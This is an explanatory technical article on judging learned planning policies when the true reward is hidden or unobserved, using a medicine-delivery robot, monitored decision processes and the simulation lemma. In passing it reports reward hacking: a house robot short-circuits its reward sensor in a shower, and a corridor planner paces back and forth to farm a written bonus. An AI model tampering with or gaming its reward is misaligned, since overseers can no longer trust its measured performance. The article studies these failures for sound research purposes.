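# How to assess a learned planning policy when its reward cannot be observed

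## What does it mean for a planning policy to be fit for purpose, and why can its reward be hidden?

A planning policy is the rule by which a robot, vehicle or other automated agent chooses its next action as it works towards a distant goal. Engineers usually obtain one by optimisation. They define a score for good behaviour, and a training algorithm or search procedure looks for the behaviour that scores highest. Assessing a policy means judging whether it does its job well enough. For machines that work among people, this is often difficult because the score omits parts of the job, and much of what people want from the machine goes unmeasured, comes to light weeks later, or costs more to find out than the run was worth.

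### The decision process and its return

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries chilled medicines along the pavement from a pharmacy to patients' homes. Its task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in, described by features such as its position, its battery level and whether someone is blocking its way. The actions are what it can do in each state, such as drive on, turn or wait. Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a reward fourteen minutes away counts 87% as much as the same reward now.

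A policy, written π, gives the action (or the probability of each action) in every state. Some policies are trained networks that turn camera images directly into motor commands. Others use a planner, which searches possible courses of action for the one with the best predicted reward, within limits on time, depth and permitted actions. The predictions come from a model, the agent's estimate of what each action will lead to. This estimate can differ from the town's actual transition probabilities.

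Suppose the designers award 100 points for reaching the patient's door and subtract 1 for every minute on the way and 500 if the bumper registers a contact. A fourteen-minute trip without contact earns 86. The return is the total reward over one complete run, or rollout, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with the discount factor γ set to 1 here to keep the sums easy. The usual measure of the policy is its expected return, J(π) = E[G], the average over all the runs it could produce with the given mix of addresses, weather and passers-by.

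Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that people can observe the outcomes of single runs but never J itself. Averaging the returns of actual runs gives an unbiased estimate of J. Ten deliveries, nine with a return of 86 and one with a contact at −414, have a mean of 36, which matches none of the ten returns. This estimate may also be far from J. If contacts happen on one trip in fifty, J is 76, and the pharmacy was unlucky to have one in only ten trips.

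### True objective, written reward and proxy

Any definition of J ranks all possible policies, and different definitions generally rank them differently, so it matters which quantity J averages. For the medicine robot, J could average at least three different quantities.

The true objective is what the pharmacy and the people around it want, whether or not anyone has written it down: the right medicine reaches the right patient in time and in usable condition, without harm or nuisance to anyone on the way. The written reward is the formula with the 100, the 1 and the 500. A proxy is any cheaper measurement that stands in for the ground-truth outcome. Measuring that outcome here would require a pharmacist at the door to open the box and test the contents. No pharmacy would pay for that on every delivery, so the manager looks at the star rating that patients leave in an app.

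Suppose the robot makes a delivery on a hot afternoon. It waits four minutes in full sun for a gap in a crowd and reaches the door after fourteen minutes instead of ten. The written reward is 86, close to the 90 that the fastest possible trip would have earned. The patient, annoyed at the wait, gives three stars out of five, and this rating is the proxy. But the delivery has failed, because the medicine has warmed past its limit and no longer works, although it looks unchanged. A shaded detour of eighteen minutes would have kept the medicine usable, yet it would have lowered the written reward to 82 and the rating to perhaps two stars.

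The two errors have separate causes. The formula has no term for temperature, while the rating reflects only what a patient can notice, so adding a temperature term to the formula would not make the ratings any less misleading. Even when a formula includes a term, someone has to choose how much weight to give it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a doughnut truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang. The written reward uses admittedly arbitrary values of −100 for each time step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck and +1,000 for arrival. With those values, being caught once is penalised as much as ten extra time steps on the road, and the bakery's owner may or may not agree with that weighting.

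### Fitness needs a standard, a task and a setting

We can't judge whether a return of 76 is good until someone says what would be enough. The same paper provides useful terms for this, although it is mainly about machine self-confidence, an agent's own estimate of its competence. An agent works in a context and produces outcomes. An evaluator, such as a dispatcher, a business owner or a city official, compares those outcomes with a competency standard, which consists of one or more benchmarks for acceptable performance. For the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues suggest an expected delivery time, a rate of successful deliveries, an acceptable fraction of damaged doughnuts, or the number of police tickets and complaints.

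Fitness for purpose is then a relation with several terms. A policy π is fit if its performance on the true objective, for a stated task in a stated setting, reaches a threshold c:

J_true(π; task, setting) ≥ c

Because the evaluator can only estimate the left-hand side, the standard should also include a tolerance, which is the highest chance of a wrong verdict the evaluator will accept. For the pharmacy, the standard might require that on trips of up to 5 km, at air temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees, at least 98% of medicines reach the right patient within half an hour and below their temperature limit. It might also allow at most a 5% chance of approving a robot that falls short.

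The same software may fail if the temperature rises to 35 degrees, and a change of cargo may also change the verdict. Israelsen and colleagues remark that a truck able to deliver doughnuts is just as likely to be able to deliver bread or medical supplies, since the cargo does not make the task fundamentally harder. That is true if the standard only requires the truck to arrive, but not if it includes a temperature limit. A single average also cannot always represent a standard. The pharmacy might accept 2% of deliveries being late but no medicine going to the wrong person, in which case it needs a separate threshold for each.

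The best available policy may therefore still be unfit for purpose. Training runs often produce many candidates, and comparing them shows which is best but not whether it is good enough. If four candidates succeed on 91%, 88%, 80% and 72% of deliveries and the standard is 98%, none of them is fit.

### How a reward comes to be hidden

A reward is hidden when the person assessing the policy does not know the true outcome of some or all of the behaviour being assessed. This can happen for different reasons, which have different remedies.

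Sometimes nobody records the outcome. The medicine box has no thermometer, and no log records the pedestrian who stepped into the road to let the robot past. In other cases, measuring the outcome uses up time or materials. The pharmacist could test every box, but that would take an hour's work and spoil a dose. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) cites earlier work on tasks whose reward is "clearly defined but costly to evaluate", such as designing molecules, where each score may require a heavy simulation or a laboratory experiment. The paper adds that some policies that balance several goals need the reward as an input while they run, because they choose the next action partly by how much of each reward they have collected so far. In a small worked example, the best policy when the real reward is available at each step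 differs from the best policy when a proxy reward model must replace it.

Outcomes can also arrive late. The patient's health over the following month shows whether the medicine helped, but by then the robot has made several hundred more trips. Driving has a milder form of this problem. Knox and colleagues observe that much of the value of a drive lies at its end, in whether the car got there, which makes it hard to tell which of the thousands of earlier actions deserve the credit. An outcome may also be visible only from some viewpoints, as when a doorbell camera records the handover but not the journey.

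Rare events are hidden in a different sense, because a trial may be too short to include any. Everyone would notice a collision that put someone in hospital, but if this happens once in 100,000 deliveries, a trial of 1,000 deliveries has a 99% chance of including no such collision. A robot ten times as safe would most likely have the same record.

Finally, there may be no agreed reward to observe, and better sensors cannot resolve a disagreement about norms. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, residents and others as having a stake in how a car drives, and note that how much weight each should get can vary by region and even for the same car in different contexts.

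### A decision process with a monitor

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives several of these cases a common mathematical form. The environment works as before, with states, actions and a reward rᴱ at every step. A monitor sits between the environment and the agent. It has its own states (the owner is at home, the sensor has power), actions (ask for feedback, press a button) and reward rᴹ, typically a small penalty for asking. At each step the monitor returns either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". The agent's task is to maximise the discounted sum of rᴱ + rᴹ, including every rᴱ that it never sees.

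Their example is a household robot that spills water while the owner is out. The floor may dry before anyone comes home, so the robot never gets negative feedback, but the spill was still bad. The monitor affects what the agent sees, not how good the action was, and the formalism models the two separately so that an unobserved spill isn't treated as a harmless one. This differs from the older partially observable decision process, where the agent is unsure which state it is in. Here the robot can know its state exactly and still not know how well it is doing. The formalism also differs from a sparse reward, where the agent sees a zero at most steps, because a zero is information about the reward and ⊥ is not.

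Treating an unobserved reward (⊥) as a reward of zero can change what a policy learns. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one, 0.2 for pouring water on the floor, and 0.2 for each step on which it asked to see its reward. The best policy waters correctly and never asks, but the robot has to ask for a while to learn which plants to water. When the training algorithm replaced each ⊥ with a zero, the robot kept asking at every step, probably because watering a dry plant earned a net 0.8 with a request and appeared to earn nothing without one. When the algorithm discarded the unobserved steps, the robot learned to ask only when it watered. A third version trained a reward model on the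 observed steps and used its predictions on every step. With this version, the robot soon stopped asking and settled on the best policy. This is a toy world, though the results hardly varied over ten repetitions. A fleet manager who counts every delivery without a complaint as a delivery without a problem makes the same mistake as the first algorithm.

The formalism usually assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning it returns either the real reward or nothing. Broken sensors and flattering reviews violate this assumption.

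### Two worlds with the same data

Without further assumptions, an assessor can learn nothing about rewards that stay unobserved, and a small example is enough to prove this.

The robot can reach a patient through the park or along the high street. Both routes take fourteen minutes, and the robot always arrives. A delivery is worth 1 if the medicine is intact and 0 if it has spoiled, but nobody opens the box to check. In World 1, the sun in the park spoils every dose, while doses sent along the high street arrive intact. The park policy therefore has J = 0 and the high-street policy has J = 1. In World 2, the values are reversed because the park is harmless and the cobbles on the high street spoil every dose by shaking it.

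Let D be any record of any number of trips. It contains positions, actions and times, and a ⊥ wherever the condition of the medicine should be. The movements of the robot follow the same probabilities in both worlds and the monitor behaves identically, so for every possible record

P(D | World 1) = P(D | World 2)

Any assessment method takes D and produces a verdict, perhaps with some randomness. Let p be the probability that the method rates the park policy better. Since D has the same distribution in both worlds, p is also the same in both. The method is wrong with probability p in World 1 and 1 − p in World 2, and at least one of these is one half or more. No method can therefore guarantee to do better than a coin toss, whatever the number of trips.

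Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version for rewards that the agent sees but that may be false. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, they pair each world whose true reward is R with another whose true reward is 1 − R, and choose the corruption in the second so that the observed rewards are identical. Over t steps, any policy's true returns in the two worlds add up to t, so a higher return in one means an equally lower return in the other. Any policy's worst-case regret (its largest shortfall, across the possible worlds, against the best policy for each world) is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor to the maximum. A person can see that the shower reading is false, but the data alone are also consistent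 with the shower reading being right and the reward for baking cakes being false. Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state precisely what the connection is.

Some hidden rewards cannot change which policy is best. If the high street beats the park by 5 points in visible reward, and the condition of the medicine can add at most 1, the high street wins in every world compatible with the data. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in the journal version of *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a monitored problem solvable when some policy is optimal in every such world and unsolvable when none is. They call it hopeless when every policy is optimal in at least one such world, as happens when no reward is ever visible.

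An unsolvable problem needs something from outside the data, such as an assumption. Everitt and colleagues consider a set of states that the designers have certified as free of corruption, such as the laboratory, with a limit on how many other states can be corrupt. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, prefer pessimism, which assigns the lowest possible value to any reward that can never be observed. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but it can never see which is on the left. It takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. In the medicine example, pessimism scores both routes at 0, so it cautiously approves neither and can't help choose between them.

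Another assumption is that similar situations have similar rewards. This lets a reward model estimate rewards that were not observed, and it was enough for near-optimal behaviour in some formally unsolvable plant-watering worlds. But the model can extrapolate wrongly to situations unlike those it was trained on. As a precaution, Mohammedalamen and Bowling draw N different reward models and improve the policy's average performance under the k models where it does worst.

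The assessor can also accept a loss in exchange for an observation. In the medicine example, opening one box from each route is enough to show which route spoils the medicine, because spoilage there is certain or impossible. Real outcomes vary, so they require more observations. The loss may be one that a well-informed agent would avoid. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other, where the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. The best finished policy never presses the button, but neither does a learner that always takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, so that learner keeps collecting the nearer, smaller coin.

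The remaining option is a proxy, such as a cheap strip in the lid that changes colour above a certain temperature. In World 1, the strip reveals the problem with the park route. In World 2, it shows nothing wrong on either route because it does not react to shaking. The strip can replace the missing observation only if heat is what spoils medicines, and testing that assumption requires opening some boxes.

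### Level and order

A proxy can be right about how well a policy performs (the level), which of several policies performs better (the order), or both. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that choosing among candidates requires only their relative values, whereas a decision to deploy may need an absolute measure to judge the cost and danger. Assessing fitness therefore requires the level, while the order is enough for selection.

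The standard summary of order is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. As *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it, the assessor ranks the policies by the proxy and again by their actual values, then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. Suppose the pharmacy has four policies, a standard of 85% intact deliveries, and two proxies: the strip in the lid, and a phone survey of patients.

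| Policy | Truly intact | Lid strip | Phone survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 82% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 88% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 71% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 59% |

The strip turns red too early and reads 20 points low throughout, but it ranks the policies correctly, so ρ = 1. The survey is off by only 4.5 points on average, but it swaps A and B. This gives d = 1 for each of them and 0 for the others, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Someone using the strip picks A, the right policy, but then rejects it because its reading misses the standard. With the survey, they pick B and approve it, although it really delivers 80%. That choice is 10 points worse than the best candidate, a loss called the regret. Many papers report regret alongside ρ because ρ ignores how far apart the swapped policies were. A proxy with no error of level also ranks the policies correctly, but the strip shows that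 a proxy can rank them correctly and still get their levels wrong.

A high ρ also means less when the policies are few or far apart. Four policies have only 24 possible orders, so an uninformative proxy would rank them correctly about 4% of the time.

Learned simulators can underestimate or overestimate a policy's success rate. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model ranked eight variants of a robot policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model makes the more dangerous error of overestimating success, because its generated videos show completed tasks where the grasp had failed. On the fitted line, a policy with a true success rate of 10% appears to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% appears to succeed about 91% of the time.

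If the error in level is constant, a few real trials can correct it. Testing policies A and B properly would reveal the strip's 20-point offset, and the pharmacy could add it back for C and D. But the pharmacy can't assume that the offset is the same for every policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two learned world models with a conventional simulator on eight policies whose success rates range from 29.3% to 85.0%. The paper's own model ranked the policies exactly as the simulator did, and its success rates differed from the simulator's by 2.8 points on average. The other model's ranking was also close (ρ = 0.90), but its errors were larger for better policies, and it underrated the best three by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. An offset measured on weak policies would have been too small for the strong ones, which are the candidates for deployment.

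## How do the reward, the model and the planner together determine how good the policy is?

A planner searches for the actions that its model predicts will earn the most written reward. The resulting policy can do badly on the true objective because the written reward leaves something out, because the model predicts the wrong consequences, or because the planner stops before it finds the best plan. Israelsen and colleagues treat these as separate factors in an agent's competence and call them alignment quality, model quality and solver quality. One error can hide or offset another, so fixing only one sometimes makes the policy worse.

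### A bound on the loss

The worst case follows from a short calculation. Let J_true(π) be the expected return of policy π on the true objective, as before. Let J_plan(π) be the planner's valuation of π, which is the written reward π would collect if the model were correct. The largest valuation error, E, is the largest gap between J_true and J_plan over all policies and starting states. The planner's shortfall, d, is how far J_plan(π̂) falls below the best achievable J_plan, where π̂ is the policy the planner chooses.

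If π* is the best policy on the true objective, the loss from using π̂ instead is

J_true(π*) − J_true(π̂) = [J_true(π*) − J_plan(π*)] + [J_plan(π*) − J_plan(π̂)] + [J_plan(π̂) − J_true(π̂)]

From left to right, the brackets contain the amount by which the planner undervalues the best policy, the gap between the two policies in the planner's own terms, and the amount by which the planner overvalues its own choice. The two valuation errors are at most E each, and the gap is at most d. Therefore

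loss ≤ 2E + d

The size of E depends on how wrong the reward and the model are at each step. Let e_R be the largest difference between true and written reward for any state and action. Let e_P be the largest L1 distance between true and predicted next-state probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. If the robot moves forward with probability 90% and slips with 10%, but the model predicts 91% and 9%, the L1 distance is 0.02. True rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, so no policy can be worth more than Rmax/(1 − γ).

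For any one policy, write V(s) for its true expected return from state s and W(s) for the planner's valuation. With R_w for the written reward, P_m for the model's probabilities and a for the policy's action in s,

V(s) − W(s) = [R(s,a) − R_w(s,a)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P_m(s′|s,a)] V(s′) + γ Σ P_m(s′|s,a) [V(s′) − W(s′)]

The reward difference is at most e_R. In the sum that contains P − P_m, both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) changes nothing. If we subtract the middle of the range, no value is further than Rmax/(2(1 − γ)) from zero, and the sum contributes at most γ·e_P·Rmax/(2(1 − γ)). The remaining sum averages the same valuation error one step later, so it is at most γE. Solving for E gives

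E ≤ e_R/(1 − γ) + γ·e_P·Rmax/(2(1 − γ)²)

Researchers call this result the simulation lemma. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it in the same form, term by term. The original version, in Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), has a different form. They needed to know how often an agent must visit a state before it can rely on its estimates there. They proved that if every reward and every transition probability is correct to within α, and α is of the order of (ε/(N·T·G))², then every policy's return is correct to within ε. Here N is the number of states, T the horizon and G the largest return possible in T steps. An error of α in each probability adds up to an L1 distance of at most Nα, and 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to T, so the newer formula requires an α of the order of ε/(N·T·G). The original condition was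 the square of this, which is much stricter. Both versions require a more accurate model as the horizon grows.

Suppose the reward and transition errors are both 0.02, Rmax is 1 and the planner's shortfall is 0.1. At γ = 0.9, a policy can be worth at most 10. The reward error adds 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 to E and the transition error adds 0.9 × 0.02/(2 × 0.01) = 0.9, so E is at most 1.1 and the loss is at most 2 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 2.3 out of 10. At γ = 0.99, the same errors give E ≤ 2 + 99 = 101 and a loss of at most 202.1. This bound rules out nothing, because no policy can be worth more than 100.

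### Why the bound is loose, and what it still teaches

Part of the looseness comes from how the proof handles compounding. It lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step without limit, so that after 100 steps the true and predicted distributions may have nothing in common. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the two distributions instead. At least 99% of it survives each step, so at least 37% is left after 100 steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, they obtain

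E ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R)/(1 − γ(1 − e_P/2))

and construct a pair of worlds that reaches this limit exactly. In the true world, the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1. In the model, that state pays 1 − e_R and the agent has a chance of e_P/2 at each step of dropping into a state that pays nothing, for good. At γ = 0.99 and with the errors above, E falls from 101 to 50.8. But the loss bound doubles E, which gives 101.6 with the planner's shortfall, so even the best possible version of the lemma guarantees nothing here.

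The rest of the bound's looseness comes from worst-case assumptions. The errors e_R and e_P are maxima over all states, including those the robot never enters. The factor of 2 also assumes that the planner undervalues the best policy and overvalues its own by the full amount at the same time. A large reward error can also be harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves which changes to a reward preserve the order of all policies. These are multiplying the reward by a positive constant, shifting reward among an action's possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any function Φ of the state (potential shaping). For example, doubling every reward can make e_R as large as Rmax without changing any decision of a perfect planner.

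The bound is still useful for comparing the three sources of error. The reward error's contribution grows with the horizon, and the transition error's grows roughly with the square of the horizon. In the example at γ = 0.9, the transition error accounts for 1.8 of the 2.3, the reward error for 0.4 and the planner for 0.1, so a perfect planner would only lower the bound to 2.2. However, an assessor can rarely compute the bound for a real robot, because e_R is unknown when the true reward is hidden. The derivation also assumes that the true objective depends only on the states and actions in the robot's model. This assumption fails when the objective depends on something the model leaves out, such as the temperature of a medicine box without a thermometer.

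A 2026 variant shows that the policy itself affects how much a model error matters. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) considers worlds without randomness and measures the model's error ε_dyn as a distance between the predicted and the actual next state. That error is multiplied by

γ·L_r(1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ·L_f(1 + L_π)))

where L_r, L_f and L_π limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly. The formula holds only if γ·L_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.6 and L_r = 1, a policy with L_π = 0.5 multiplies the model's error by up to 71. A more reactive policy, with L_π = 0.8, multiplies it by up to 579. An engineer who certifies the model with the first policy has therefore learned little about its use with the second.

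### A corridor in which the errors interact

A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor and can step left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a charger at cell −1 and 10 for reaching a goal at cell 4. Reaching either ends the run, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. The true penalty for each step is 0.2, and there is no discounting. Walking straight to the goal therefore gives a total reward of 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, and going to the charger gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

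The first planner looks two steps ahead, takes one step and plans again. On the true reward, it compares 0.8 for the charger with −0.4 for two steps towards a goal that is still out of range, so it goes to the charger. If the designers instead write a reward that drops the step penalty and adds 1 for every step towards the goal, the charger is worth 1 and two forward steps are worth 2. The robot then keeps walking until the goal comes into range and earns 9.2 on the true objective, even though the written reward differs from that objective.

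The second planner computes a single plan of up to 100 steps and carries it out. With the true reward, the robot walks straight to the goal and earns 9.2. With the written reward, the best plan takes 52 steps forward and 48 back, reaching the goal on the last step. This plan earns 62 in written reward but 10 − 20 = −10 in true reward. If the planner made a new 100-step plan after every step, the robot would never enter the goal, because more pacing would always score higher.

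Suppose the model also wrongly marks cell 3 as blocked, so it predicts that a step into that cell produces no movement and no bonus. The true returns of all eight combinations are as follows.

| Planner and reward | Correct model | Cell 3 marked as blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, true reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two steps, written reward | 9.2 | −20 |
| 100-step plan, true reward | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 100-step plan, written reward | −10 | −20 |

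The faulty model makes no difference to the two-step planner on the true reward, because its predictions never reach cell 3. The 100-step planner's score falls by 8.4 points, because the charger now appears to be the best destination. The two-step planner on the written reward, which did well with the correct model, loses the most. At cell 2 it predicts 0 points for stepping forward and 1 point for stepping back and then forward again, so the robot turns round. The robot then wanders between cells 0 and 2 until the run ends.

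The bound doesn't reflect any of this, because it adds the errors as if they never cancelled. For example, the two-step planner with the written reward and the correct model has an actual loss of zero. The pacing plan has a written return of 62 and a true return of −10, so E is 72. The planner collects 14 points of written reward when 62 were available, so d is 48. The bound on the loss is therefore 2 × 72 + 48 = 192.

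### Rewards that make up for a limited planner

The bonus for forward steps helped the two-step planner because it put a reward within the planner's range. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues more generally that when an agent has limited abilities, the reward it maximises (the internal reward) should often differ from the reward by which the designer judges it (the objective reward).

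In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The internal reward combines this with a bonus for actions that the bird has not recently taken in its current cell, which makes it search systematically when no worm is in range. The researchers found the best weights for these two terms separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird moves at random whatever its reward, and from depth 8 it can always plan a route to the worm, so the designer's reward is optimal. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

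The same kind of bonus helped a bird that could plan without limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward, this bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random, which ate one every 167. With the best internal reward it ate one every 13 steps, and a bird that remembered which corridors it had searched ate one every 9.

A third version tested a faulty model. The bird's sensors could not distinguish two cells in a dark room in the middle of the grid, so its model treated them as one place. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side because the model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate one worm every 72 steps. The best internal reward included a penalty for places where the model's recent predictions had been wrong. With this penalty, the bird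 walked round the room and ate one worm every 11 steps, close to the best possible rate. Rounded versions of the reward's weights also worked in a second environment, where a fan blew the bird off course. This suggests that such rewards need not be tuned to every detail of one setting, though two small grids are weak evidence.

Sorg and colleagues found these rewards by simulating the bird many times and counting worms. Nobody can do this directly when the true outcome is hidden. Their follow-up, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), adjusts the internal reward while the agent operates, but it still needs feedback on the designer's goals.

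A compensating reward also suits a particular planner. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that its advantage disappears for an agent without limits, and in the corridor the result fell from 9.2 to −10 with a stronger planner. If the designers keep the step cost and add 1 for each forward step but subtract 1 for each backward step, pacing earns no net bonus, and with the correct model both planners go straight to the goal. This is potential shaping, with the cell number as Φ. Checks on the reward alone can detect the loophole in the original bonus, but they can't show whether the bonus helps, because that depends on the planner that uses it.

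### Longer plans need better models

Even with unlimited computing time, a deeper search is sure to help only when the model is accurate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* with 1,000 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states and 2 actions. They estimated a model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each. Then they computed the optimal policy for that model with planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how each policy did in the true process at a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps.

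In a typical process, the loss was high for very short horizons, fell to a minimum, and rose again as the horizon approached the true one. The best horizon became longer with more data. But even with 50 runs, the best planning discount factor, averaged over all the processes, stayed below 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. The planners in this experiment solved their models exactly, so the benefit of a shorter horizon was unrelated to computing time.

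Jiang and colleagues explain that a planner with a long horizon can overfit a model built from little data. At a discount factor of 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal (assuming no ties). As the discount factor rises, more policies become optimal for some set of transition probabilities. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal once the discount factor is high enough. A higher discount factor means a longer planning horizon, so a planner with a long horizon has more candidates to choose from, and the one it picks may look best because of chance errors in the model. Their bound on the loss has one term that shrinks as the planning horizon approaches the true one, and another that grows with the horizon and the number of candidate policies but shrinks with more data.

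A related effect appears even with an accurate simulator, because a deep search tree built from too few simulated action sequences is itself an inaccurate model. UCT is a search method that simulates many action sequences from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. Jiang and colleagues gave UCT 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated sequences per decision on RockSample, a standard test problem with hidden information. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward in each case, and the best depth increased with the number of sequences.

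A practical way to choose the horizon is to split the recorded data into three parts, plan with two, estimate the result on the third, and rotate the parts. In experiments, this gave losses close to those of the best fixed horizon at every dataset size. The method requires recorded rewards. If the records contain only the written reward, it finds the horizon that suits that reward.

How much a policy loses when the planner uses a short horizon depends on the task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016) examined this loss for accurate models, and *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extended the analysis to models with errors. The analysis uses two quantities. Action variation, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the largest L1 difference that the choice of action can make to the next-state probabilities. Value variation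 is the largest difference in value between two states under the best policy. If actions don't influence the next state, an agent that considers only the immediate reward loses nothing. In the corridor, each action fully determines the next cell, so action variation is 2 and a short-sighted planner can lose almost all the achievable value.

Lefebvre and Durand also prove that action variation cannot increase when an agent sees only a coarse summary of its state. Value variation tends to shrink, provided the policy based on the summary remains nearly optimal. This supports shorter horizons for robots with limited sensors, but Lefebvre and Durand's bound depends on the true transition probabilities, which are unknown in practice. They recommend using it to guide the choice of horizon rather than to calculate one.

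### Better predictions, worse control

Engineers usually train a model to predict the next state and judge it by its prediction error. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether models that predict better also lead to better control. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model, they averaged the reward that a planner earned with it over ten runs. They compared this average with the model's likelihood, a measure of accuracy that is high when the model assigns high probability to the next states that occurred.

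Models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from expert runs tended to produce higher reward. The relationship was weaker on data that covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range. Accuracy in states that a good policy never reaches contributes little to its reward. During training on cartpole, the reward also peaked at a very different point from where the prediction error on held-out data was lowest.

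Lambert and colleagues also searched for an accurate model that controls badly. They started with a cartpole model that gave the planner a reward of 176, compared with more than 179 for expert runs, and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward, with a heavy penalty to keep the likelihood from falling. The reward dropped to 98, averaged over five runs, while the likelihood on held-out data rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same except around one moment, when a small change in the model sent the pole off course. This proves that a model can predict well and still control badly, though not that ordinary training often produces such models.

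The planner adds to the problem because it optimises against the model. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors, like the two-step planner that went to the charger without regard to cell 3. They train the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return, so that an update to either raises the bound. An algorithm loosely based on this idea performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard. Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, giving more weight to prediction errors close to the best known trajectory. It helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance. Models trained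 only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because the planner needs reliable predictions when the cart strays from it.

It is not settled whether ordinary prediction training is inadequate. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the relationship between model accuracy and policy performance as highly nuanced, and cites work in which further gains in accuracy improved performance less and less. It also notes that, from a Bayesian point of view, learning from single steps is theoretically optimal, because they contain all the information that the model and the policy need. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable while the agent keeps to a single task, because the model only has to fit the situations that its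 policy produces, but that it becomes critical when the environment changes. For example, a medicine robot may have an excellent model of its usual pavement and a poor one of the side street it has to use during roadworks, and a test on the usual route would not reveal the difference.

### Replacing one component at a time

The equation for the loss suggests three measurements that help an engineer decide whether to repair the planner, the model or the reward. Giving the planner more time, with the same model and written reward, shows how much better a plan it could have found, as scored by that model and reward. Comparing its plan with a trusted solver's is a more systematic way to do this. Running the policy in the real environment and comparing the written reward it collects with the planner's prediction exposes the model's errors along the route the policy took. If people can establish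 the true outcome of the same runs, comparing it with the written reward exposes errors in the reward.

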